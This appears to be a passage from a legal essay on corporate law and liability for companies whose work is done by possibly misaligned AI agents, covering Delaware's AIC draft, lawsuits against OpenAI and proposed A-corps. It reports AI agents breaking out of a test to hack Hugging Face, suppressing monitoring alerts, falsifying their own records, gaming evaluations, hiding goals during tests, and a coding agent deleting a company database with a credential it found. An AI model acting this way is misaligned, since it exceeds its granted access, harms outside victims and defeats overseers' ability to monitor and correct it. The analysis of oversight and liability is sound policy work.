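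If the company instead ran 100 copies of each of ten models whose flaws were independent, the standard deviation would fall to about 31 million. However, the board would have to supervise ten systems, and models trained on similar data might still share flaws. Using copies of a single model also has an advantage, because a developer who finds the flaw can correct all 1,000 copies at once, which is impossible with 1,000 people.

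Shareholders who invest in many companies normally worry little about how much one company's results vary. But if those companies all use the same AI model, their losses may come in the same year. Diversification, which Easterbrook and Fischel described as one of the main benefits of limited liability, would then protect investors less.

### Whether this is only a strategic agency cost

Armour and Eidenmüller accepted that some internal conflicts would remain. They wrote that investors' concerns about a self-driving subsidiary would persist "in attenuated form" at its parent (page 91), and they expected strategic agency costs at the top of the firm. A defender could say that misalignment is one more such cost, and that if an AI workforce gives away stock, the law should hold to account whoever chose a bad model or failed to test it.

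Losses from misaligned AI can often be described well as strategic agency costs when a company still has a board, and this description gives directors a reason to spend money on testing. But strategic agency costs come from people who decide badly or selfishly on others' behalf, and misalignment can cause losses without such people. A sole owner, for example, might choose her company's software herself and test it as carefully as anyone could, with no executive or fellow shareholder whose interests conflict with hers. If the software has learned to please suppliers and hides this during tests, she still loses money on every order.

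Even a sole owner has an agency problem if her software has goals other than the one she set, though she would have none if it pursued her goal faithfully. The defence also fails for the fully self-driving corporation, because it has no executives left to blame.

### Whether engineering and markets will fix it

A stronger defence is that misalignment is a product defect, which developers have a strong incentive to fix because companies will not keep paying for agents that waste their money. Better training has already made some kinds of misbehaviour much rarer. On this view, corporate law does not need to address misaligned software any more than it does other faulty products.

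*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) tests part of this defence with a mathematical model of an economy. Each firm delegates computing capacity to an AI agent, which can use it for productive work or divert it to something the firm's owner does not want, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both its own score and the firm's profit.

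Prices restrain the AI agents even without supervision. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining productive AI work more profitable at the margin. Because the agents give some weight to profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits the whole economy. Pinter assumes that a disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score. Suppose a disaster would destroy half of all output, and an extra hour of productive work adds 10 to profit. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the agent values that hour at 10 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 9.5. If the chance is 40 per cent, it values the hour at 10 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 8. An agent that can gain 9 from gaming an evaluation will work in the safer economy and game the evaluation in the riskier one. Because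 diversion raises the risk, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

Extra checking is also only a partial answer. If every firm spends more on it, wages rise and productive AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the benefit. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off.

The model's central estimates imply little diversion for now, which is some support for the essay's defenders. But Pinter obtained those estimates by asking leading AI models for plausible figures and calls the exercise exploratory. Price discipline also works only on an agent that has profit among its goals, so it would not restrain one whose only aim was to please suppliers or protect other AIs.

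Markets are better at correcting faults that buyers can see. If a shopkeeper sells below cost, the losses show up in the accounts within weeks. A hidden goal is more like a fault in a used car, the standard example of hidden information, also used by Rauba and colleagues. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good cars leave the market. If companies cannot tell which models are well aligned, they will not pay extra for alignment, and developers will have less reason to provide it. A warranty could help, because offering one would be expensive for a developer that knows its model is faulty. However, software suppliers often limit their liability by contract.

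More reliable agents may not reduce the total loss, because owners trust them with more. If an agent controls 10 million and 1 per cent is lost to misalignment, the loss is 100,000. If the rate falls to 0.2 per cent and the owner lets the agent control 100 million, the loss rises to 200,000. The owner may be richer overall, as with a talented human manager, but still has to watch the agent.

The engineering solution's tests, records and spending limits are forms of monitoring and bonding, so they are agency costs too. They may well cost less than today's boards and auditors, and in ordinary commercial work AI agents have mostly done what their owners asked. Armour and Eidenmüller could therefore be right that shareholders will lose less to disloyalty than they do now. But somebody still has to decide how much to spend on these safeguards and whether to believe the results. Managers who make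 these decisions may economise on tests that would expose a poor choice of software. If a company has no managers, its shareholders must decide themselves or trust the software to check itself.

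## Whether liability to outsiders still prevents harm when owners cannot steer the AI

Armour and Eidenmüller relied mainly on liability to protect people outside the company. When an AI workforce runs the company, liability prevents harm in four steps:

1. A court orders the company to pay, or an insurer raises the premium because a court might.
2. The owners lose money.
3. The owners change the AI's instructions.
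4. The AI workforce obeys.

Disputes about insurance and judgment-proof companies concern the second step. The fourth step is internal control, which shareholders also need for the company to earn them money. Owners who can't stop a purchasing agent from overpaying suppliers will probably struggle to stop it from buying from a supplier that poisons a river. The essay predicts that the law will focus less on internal control and more on harm to outsiders, but liability prevents that harm largely through internal control.

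Armour and Eidenmüller could pass over the fourth step because of the fidelity assumption. Human employees don't always obey, but the law can also punish them directly. A driver who skips a brake check may lose his licence or go to prison, but these penalties don't threaten an AI agent. An agent that has the company's profit among its goals may take expected damages into account without new instructions. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get a passing grade, which a fine on OpenAI would not have affected.

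### A taxi that skips its brake checks

In the earlier taxi example, a precaution that costs 8,000 a year cuts the yearly chance of an accident that does 5,000,000 of harm from 1 to 0.2 per cent, which prevents 40,000 of expected harm. Suppose the precaution is a contract with a garage for nightly brake checks, and the owner is rich enough to pay for any accident in full. The AI that schedules the taxi has learned to keep it on the road while customers are waiting, so it sends the taxi to the garage only one night in ten.

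Expected harm prevented if the AI obeys one time in ten: 0.1 × 40,000 = 4,000

The owner would pay 8,000 to save 4,000, so she does not sign the contract, even though she is fully liable. Signing would be worthwhile only if the AI obeyed at least 20 per cent of the time (8,000 / 40,000). If the garage charged by the visit, she would pay 800 to save 4,000 and would sign, but nine-tenths of the preventable harm would remain.

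Suppose the taxi earns 45,000 a year before safety spending and damages. The owner can, however, spend 12,000 a year on a lock that usually keeps the taxi from starting without a recent check, which raises obedience to 90 per cent. She can also replace the AI with a human dispatcher, who costs 20,000 more and never skips a check.

| What the owner does | Safety spending | Expected damages | Profit |
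|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50,000 | −5,000 |
| Signs the garage contract | 8,000 | 46,000 | −9,000 |
| Signs it and fits the lock | 20,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| Signs it and hires the dispatcher | 28,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Takes the taxi off the road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She fits the lock. If nobody sold one, she would hire the dispatcher, and if she could not find a dispatcher, she would withdraw the taxi. All three choices reduce harm even though the AI never responds to the threat of damages. Without liability, she would leave the brakes unchecked and keep the whole 45,000. Liability also pays the victims when an accident happens anyway.

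Liability can still prevent harm by influencing the decisions people make about the AI, such as whether to use it and what to let it physically do. In Bayern's company without members, nobody is left to make those decisions, so the AI would have to restrict itself.

The owner also has to know that the AI is skipping the checks. If she has one taxi, she might wait a century for an accident to reveal it. An insurer that covers 1,000 such taxis would see about nine accidents a year where it expected two, and would soon ask why. The insurer's ability to notice the problem is a better argument for compulsory insurance than the essay's, which was that insurance provides money for victims and charges safer companies less. But the insurer can notice skipped checks this way only when they cause frequent accidents, not when they risk a disaster that has never happened.

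### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties.

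California Attorney General Bonta does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately runs experiments without safeguards that it builds into its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

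OpenAI says it did not discover the loss of control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. A company in that position cannot give its agents better instructions in time, however much it stands to lose. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

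OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. No court had tested the suit's allegations when California filed it.

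Pusateri's point about other laboratories would be a weak defense against a claim of negligence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry did not use them. If no laboratories can reliably control their agents, that may be a reason for them to run fewer experiments.

California's theory fits a misaligned workforce well, because it puts the fault in the human decision to run the test. The remedy should also target human decisions. A judge could order OpenAI to cut its test agents off from the internet, and employees could carry that out. In a separate suit in September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked for an order that would be harder to comply with. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*,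 the group wants an injunction that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit is without merit. A company that could not steer its agents could be sure of obeying such an injunction only by confining them or switching them off.

### Blaming "rogue" agents

American officials have little patience with the idea that the agents were to blame. The California Attorney General's Office dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies", and California's AB 316 already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to investigate OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office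 (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made the argument most bluntly at a Reuters event on 25 September. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

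This is a sensible rule about who pays, since victims can't collect from software. But Ferguson also made a factual claim. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the agents knew their attack was outside the task, or with California's case, which depends on OpenAI having lost control and having had good reason to expect it.

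Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent found, in an unrelated file, a credential that could delete the data, and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation. A credential with fewer powers would have saved the database, but clearer instructions might not have. An investigator who assumes that AI does what it is told will look for the person who gave the order. In a case like this there may be no such person, so it is more useful to ask who gave the AI its access.

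Brinsa points out that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and Ferguson's record supports narrower liability than they suggest. In 2024 he objected when the FTC penalised a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews. He thought a supplier should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product illegally. He has not explained how that test would apply when the software breaks the law without acting on anyone's behalf.

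### Crimes that nobody intended

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's summer, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes him and explains why an indictment is unlikely. Under the Justice Department's rules for the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI asked for or suggested the attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the present statute.

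LoPucki predicted this gap for founders who give a program a goal and then give up control of it, but it also exists for a company that never meant to give up control. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) also thinks Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes a person intended the break-in.

Lawyers have suggested several ways round the problem:

- **Repetition.** Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom CyberScoop interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know. After several, another one is at least "knowing".
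- **Wilful blindness.** Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In July it knew of no case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents.
- **Recklessness.** Another firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), points to a clause of the Act on reckless damage. It thinks a company that disables an AI's safeguards but leaves it connected to outside networks could fall under that clause.

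The wording of the clause is a problem for the recklessness argument. The clause covers someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the entry. Kajunju's argument has a similar weakness, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular one.

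Even a successful prosecution would deter only people who had a decision to make. Fear of prison might have stopped an OpenAI employee from starting the test, but it could not have prevented an order to attack, because no employee was going to give one. A legislature that wanted criminal law to deter such decisions could make it an offence to run agents recklessly, and define recklessness by what the person knew about the model and its environment at launch.

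Liu reports that Ohm prefers strict liability, at least when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models may fall outside that list. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, stated the principle more broadly as "if you break it, you pay for it". He plans a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

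### Harm too large to pay for, or too scattered to claim

Some disasters would cost more than any company and its insurers could pay. Suppose a developer is worth 50 billion and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 200 billion. It would pay at most 50 billion, so it has no financial reason to consider the other 150 billion, which amounts to an expected loss of 0.001 × 150 billion = 150 million a year. Pro rata shareholder liability would recover some of the shortfall, but the shareholders may be among the victims, and the courts may not be working.

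*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts charge for the risk of a catastrophe beforehand, because nobody could collect the full damages afterward. When an AI causes a smaller accident through a failure that could also have caused a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or something close to it, but Weil would not require either.

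If the developer's agents cause two small break-ins a year, each doing 1 million in damage, the court would add 75 million to each award, so the developer would pay the missing 150 million.

The addition depends on an estimate of the risk, though. If the true chance is 0.01 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, the right addition is 7.5 million, and if it is 1 per cent, 750 million. A jury would have little evidence for choosing among these figures. The American constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. Nine times the compensation would be 9 million, about an eighth of the 75 million in the example. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and most of Weil's potential victims have not been injured at all. A legislature could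 avoid some of these difficulties by taxing dangerous AI, but it would still have to estimate the risk.

Several states, including California, also bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, so even with compulsory insurance, a small company there would pay only what it had. And for a misaligned AI, the proposal depends on small accidents coming first. If an agent behaved well until it could do enormous damage, the courts would have no earlier case in which to charge for the risk.

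Other harm is large in total but small for each victim. If a million organisations each spend an extra $200 on security, they lose $200 million together, but none of them will hire a lawyer to recover $200. The California Attorney General's Office argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A public nuisance suit is a reasonable answer, because the state can act for all the victims and ask a judge to end the danger before it injures anyone.

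The state still has to learn about the danger. According to Liu, Andy Kim worried at the Senate hearing that many incidents never become public. If victims trace only a quarter of the harm to the company that caused it, the company expects to pay only a quarter of the cost. AI agents that falsify their own records would lower that share without anyone at the company deciding to cover anything up.

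### Rules that do not work through the owners' losses

A government can also restrict an AI directly, regardless of what its owners stand to lose. The mildest such restriction is testing before release. According to Legis1, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed American departments to develop classified tests of AI and a voluntary arrangement for early government access to the most advanced models. The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports that the administration soon urged first Anthropic and then OpenAI to restrict access to their strongest models.

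A test before release can miss faults that an AI hides. It also would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack took place during a test and most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The conditions under which AIs are tested therefore need rules too.

Licensing could cover those conditions. For example, an agency could require a licence to run AI agents that are able to attack computer networks, and refuse it to a company that could not show how it would contain them. The agency could act before anyone was harmed, and even if the company could not pay damages. Armour and Eidenmüller objected to letting officials choose which companies may exist, but a licence for one dangerous activity would not restrict the right to form a company. Finding the expertise would be harder than in aviation, where regulators can approve an aircraft because engineers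 understand fairly well why wings fail. An AI regulator would have to judge methods of control that the developers themselves have misjudged, and would sometimes refuse safe projects.

Shutting an AI down requires less knowledge than steering it, so a company may be able to stop a system that it cannot steer. In July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down, suspend or slow their most advanced models. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to do so, and penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

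Someone must notice the danger before they can order a shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. According to Boone, California also says that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The harm at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it. A shutdown power is therefore most useful against harm that builds up over days, and it is useful only if the alarm runs on systems the agents cannot tamper with.

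The law could also require every company that uses AI agents to name a person who is legally responsible for them. This would give prosecutors and victims someone with money and freedom to lose. If that person were responsible for everything the AI did, competent people would refuse the job and companies would hire one of LoPucki's nominees. Making the person responsible only for a short list of human decisions would be fairer and probably more effective: approving each launch, limiting the agents' access, keeping the agents' records where the agents cannot reach them, and making sure that someone can stop the agents. A court could use documents to establish whether the person had done these things. Shareholders worried about an AI that gives away stock would also want someone to do this job.

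## Proposals of 2026 for companies run by AI

Armour and Eidenmüller expected countries to compete for self-driving corporations, at least at first by offering lax rules. They doubted that applying the law of the place where a company's managers work would prevent this. They advised any state that stopped requiring human directors to replace that requirement with other protections. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for AI-run companies on 29 May 2026, and Delaware's government drafted one dated 2 June.

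### The market for AI-run companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for "non-human corporations" run completely by AI agents (Landymore, 2026, *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*). The Marshall Islands already permits decentralised autonomous organisations, which typically run on rules written into software (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

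More than 2 million companies have their legal home in Delaware. Their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. The Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In April, the investor Mark Cuban had posted that an American state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's project.

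This is the competition Armour and Eidenmüller predicted, but Delaware's draft is stricter than the state's existing LLC law. A founder can already try to put software in charge of an ordinary LLC, as Bayern proposed, without a committee's permission or a minimum amount of capital. The draft does not change the LLC statute, so its conditions apply only to founders who choose the new form. In return, they would get clearer rules about the owner's liability and a chance to have other Delaware laws waived. A business that needs a licence no software can hold might find the waiver more valuable than the liability rules.

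The draft would also let Delaware make agreements with foreign regulators and admit companies authorised elsewhere. Such agreements could become a shared standard, which Armour and Eidenmüller wanted model laws to provide. The agreements could also let in companies approved under weaker rules.

### How Delaware's AIC would work

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is the draft that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. For now it would confine AICs to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some rules. The trial would work as follows:

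1. A company formed in Delaware applies. It describes the business, the risks to the public, the rules it wants waived and its plan for stopping.
2. A committee normally decides within 30 days. Its ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. An agency can refuse to have its own rules waived, but a rejected applicant cannot appeal.
3. The applicant forms an AIC, becomes its only owner and names an AI agent as its manager.
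4. The AIC has up to 24 months to complete its test. The sandbox itself closes 30 months after it opens.

Because only companies can apply, every AIC in the trial would be a subsidiary. Armour and Eidenmüller expected self-driving subsidiaries to come first, although they had narrow AI in mind. An AIC also has no minority shareholders to protect, so the draft avoids the harder case of a listed company whose scattered investors must supervise software.

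The committee has the kind of discretion over admission that Armour and Eidenmüller opposed because founders cannot predict how it will be used. Such discretion seems easier to defend in a short trial than in a permanent law. It also matters because the draft excludes only banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the principal drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, chuckled and said "fair enough", but he did not believe a company would do that in the real world. Armour and Eidenmüller had used a nuclear plant as their example of a business whose goals the public might want to restrict.

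The trial may be narrower than its supporters suggest. The draft allows an AIC to test its business only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Under that wording, an AI-run shop such as Andon Market could not serve the public. This may be unintended, since the draft also provides for complaints about consumer protection.

An AIC must dissolve if it has no owner, and it cannot own another AIC. These rules exclude Bayern's company without members and his pair of companies that own each other. They do not guarantee that a human ultimately owns the business, because the owner can be an LLC and the draft does not forbid another AIC from owning that LLC. The owner must name a human representative, but the draft does not require this person to supervise the software.

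### What a victim could collect

The owner's protection depends mainly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". To qualify, an AIC must meet five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its kind of business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that minimum amount in cash or something close to cash.

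The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft suggests no figure. If it were 250,000, an AIC with vans worth 900,000, cash of 200,000 and debts of 500,000 would fail the test. Its assets of 1.1 million would exceed the required 750,000, but its cash would be 50,000 below the minimum.

If the AIC passed the test when it caused an accident, a court could not make the owner pay merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. The owner loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. "Wilful" violations include those that the owner should have recognised as illegal. The owner is also liable for allowing business that she knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

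These exceptions depend on what the owner did or should have known. Suppose an AIC's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's computers to read its prices. An owner who had no reason to expect this would probably keep her protection, while one who had seen the agent try it before would probably lose it. A victim could also sue the owner for her own carelessness, such as running a model she knew was dangerous, because the draft does not protect owners from liability for their own conduct.

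Two parts of the draft seem to conflict over how far the owner is protected. Suppose an AIC with 400,000 in cash, no debts and the same minimum of 250,000 injures a stranger and owes 5 million. The AIC may have been adequately capitalised at the time, so the owner seems protected. But the draft also requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty.

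Contribution needed after the accident: 5,000,000 + 250,000 − 400,000 = 4,850,000

Read literally, the duty to add capital would make the owner pay for the whole accident. That would come close to abolishing limited liability for AICs, though it would help victims only if the owner had money. But under another section, owners do not owe an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would probably choose the reading that protects owners, since Zeberkiewicz describes the liability shield as the reason to take part. The legislature should settle which reading applies before anyone is injured, because that matters more than the size of the minimum.

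A victim could also argue that 400,000 was never enough capital for a business able to cause 5 million in harm. The draft's second condition allows that argument but gives no method for deciding how much capital is enough.

Requiring insurance would have avoided much of this uncertainty, but the draft only permits it. The draft also requires an AIC to cover many of the costs its owner incurs when someone sues her as its owner, which could leave less for the victim. Once a dissolved AIC has published a notice, most claims that it has not already dealt with expire after three years, so illnesses that take longer to appear would go uncompensated. Hansmann and Kraakman identified this problem in ordinary companies, but it would be more common among AICs because each test has to end within two years.

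| Safeguard | Armour and Eidenmüller | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on goals | The law sets a corridor of permitted goals | The owner describes the business in a statement of purpose |
| Liability for harm | Strict, for algorithmic failures | Ordinary law |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Optional |
| Minimum capital | Rejected if very high | Compulsory, at a level the Secretary of State sets |
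| Liability of owners | Worth considering, in proportion to their shares | None for an adequately capitalised AIC, with exceptions |

The draft protects businesses that deal with an AIC more than it protects strangers. Before a transaction, the AIC must disclose who owns it, when the test will end and where to complain. The committee must also check that a plan protects counterparties if the test fails. An applicant must describe the risks to other people, but the committee does not have to find that the plan protects them. A pedestrian also can't refuse to deal with the AIC or ask for a guarantee, as a counterparty can.

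Capital rules that apply to each company separately would also have a weakness if AICs became common. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that owners can split a business among many small AI-run entities at almost no cost. Each entity meets its own requirement, but a victim can reach the assets of only one. The Delaware committee could refuse such a scheme during the trial. A permanent law without the committee would need another safeguard, and Zucca proposes adding up the liability of entities under common control.

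Zucca also shows why a higher capital requirement may not encourage prevention. Insurance regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to pay their losses in 99.5 per cent of years. Suppose a flaw shared by many AICs would cause a disaster in 0.2 per cent of years. The rule does not cover the worst 0.5 per cent, so fixing the flaw might not reduce the required capital. He would therefore make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for the harm.

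### An agent with "predetermined goals"

The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "to implement specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". This definition would put the fidelity assumption into law. An agent that gives away the owner's stock because training made it eager to please is not implementing a goal the owner set. Read literally, the definition would exclude that agent and leave its company without a manager. No sensible court would accept that result, because the draft's rules about AI agents would then not apply to the companies that need them most.

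An applicant must describe emergency measures for stopping "any unauthorized activity by the AI agent", but does not have to file the agent's instructions. The statement of purpose describes the business, and the operating agreement summarises the agent's structure, abilities and training. An AIC could therefore truthfully register as a taxi company without disclosing that its agent prioritises extra fares over brake checks.

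The draft handles software's knowledge and intent better. It presumes that an AIC and its agent know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. Suppose an AIC sells a warehouse on polluted land, and the model's training data included a newspaper report about the pollution. The buyer would not need to prove that the agent recalled the report, which would be very difficult. The presumption could be severe, because a general-purpose model can derive very many facts.

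Under a second presumption, the agent intended every act it took and every consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The lack of human intent makes it hard to prosecute OpenAI for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Delaware's presumption could supply the missing intent in claims under Delaware law, but a state cannot change what prosecutors must prove under the federal hacking statute. Neither presumption applies to the owner. The presumptions make it easier to win a case against the AIC but do not give it more money to pay a judgment.

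As manager, the AI agent would become the company's legal agent. It would have to follow the operating agreement and keep a signed record of every action. The draft does not explicitly give it a duty of loyalty, although ordinary agency law might impose one. The owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, whereas usually a company's managers owe them. The owner's duties would be hard to enforce because normally only the owner can sue in the AIC's name.

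### Shutdown and secrecy

Applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials suspend it. This requirement is useful, but the draft does not require a trial shutdown, so an applicant could sincerely swear to an ability they lack. The ability to stop an agent also does not help an owner who does not know what the agent is doing. By its own account, OpenAI was in that position during the attack on Hugging Face.

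A signed record that the manager writes about itself is weak evidence, since some agents in that attack falsified their own records. The draft lets officials inspect an AIC's records but does not require an independent system to keep them.

Most of what officials learn would remain confidential. They could share the records with other regulators, a grand jury or the state auditor, but the public could not demand them. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, calls transparency a "big" question for the proposal. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a business will not join a trial that reveals its methods to competitors. But accident reports could omit those methods, and insurers need such reports to price AI risks. The draft does not list insurers among those who may see the records.

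Legislators might have to decide whether to extend the Act before the committee publishes its final report. Without an extension, the Act expires 36 months after enactment. If the trial opens six months after enactment and runs for its full 30 months, it ends on the day the Act expires, and the report would be due up to six months later.

### The case for Delaware's plan and the reaction to it

In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defended the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail, and that a legal form gives victims a defined entity to sue. If the United States offers no such form, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They add that legislators could use a pilot to see what happens before they decide on a permanent law.

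The argument about a defined target is reasonable, but any company can be sued, including an LLC run by software. The risk of founders moving offshore is also real, but the AIC would do little to reduce it, because a founder who wants to hide from courts will not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. Applicants are likely to be unusually careful firms, so a successful trial would not show that AICs are safe for everyone.

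Both defenders also have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind it. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee and set the minimum capital, and she hopes a new type of company will raise revenue. Their stake doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to make the final decision on a permanent law.

They also write that "democratically determined law is the ultimate source of AI alignment". A well-aligned agent can learn from the law what people want, but the law does not give the agent a reason to comply, as Claude Fable 5's price-fixing showed.

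On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer to request documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The request does not stop the plan, but Congress could bind competing states to common rules, which Armour and Eidenmüller thought only a body like the European Union could do.

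The draft is not yet law. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the subcommittee studying the sandbox, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it before 2027. In December Markovic reported that the draft had cleared a subcommittee.

### Why personhood bans miss these companies

Other states have instead banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such American law in July 2022, and Utah followed in January 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Liebman explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that these laws stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. He describes them as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature, animals and conscious machines. By 2026 at least four states had such bans, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre,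 2026).

The bans on AI personhood would probably not stop an AI-run company. Supporters of the Idaho and Utah bans wanted to reserve personhood for human beings, but corporations have been legal persons for centuries. An AI agent can manage a company without being a legal person, because the company owns the property and signs the contracts. A legislature that wanted to prevent AI-run companies would have to regulate who may manage a company, or refuse to let companies without human managers do business in the state.

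### A company that gives the AI something to lose

*How to Count AIs* assumes the opposite of Delaware's draft. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein say that AI agents already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. They compare training an AI to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, because the puppy may learn not to urinate in the living room but still think the bedroom is allowed.

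They conclude that the law needs to influence AI agents directly as well as the people responsible for them. If an employee of a supermarket chain goes on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse to hold only the chain liable, because the employee knew the plan and could most easily have abandoned it. But an AI agent owns nothing that a court could take. They therefore propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run:

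1. The A-corp owns the money, computing power and other resources that its AIs need.
2. An act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a secure digital certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs.
3. The manager needs the resources for its own goals, so it shares control only with AIs that have the same goals.
4. A-corps that choose badly waste their resources and disappear. The survivors pursue coherent goals.
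5. When a court orders damages, the AIs lose resources they wanted, which gives them a reason to obey the law.

The certificate provides thin identity by tying each act to an A-corp and its human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to produce the thick identity that punishment requires.

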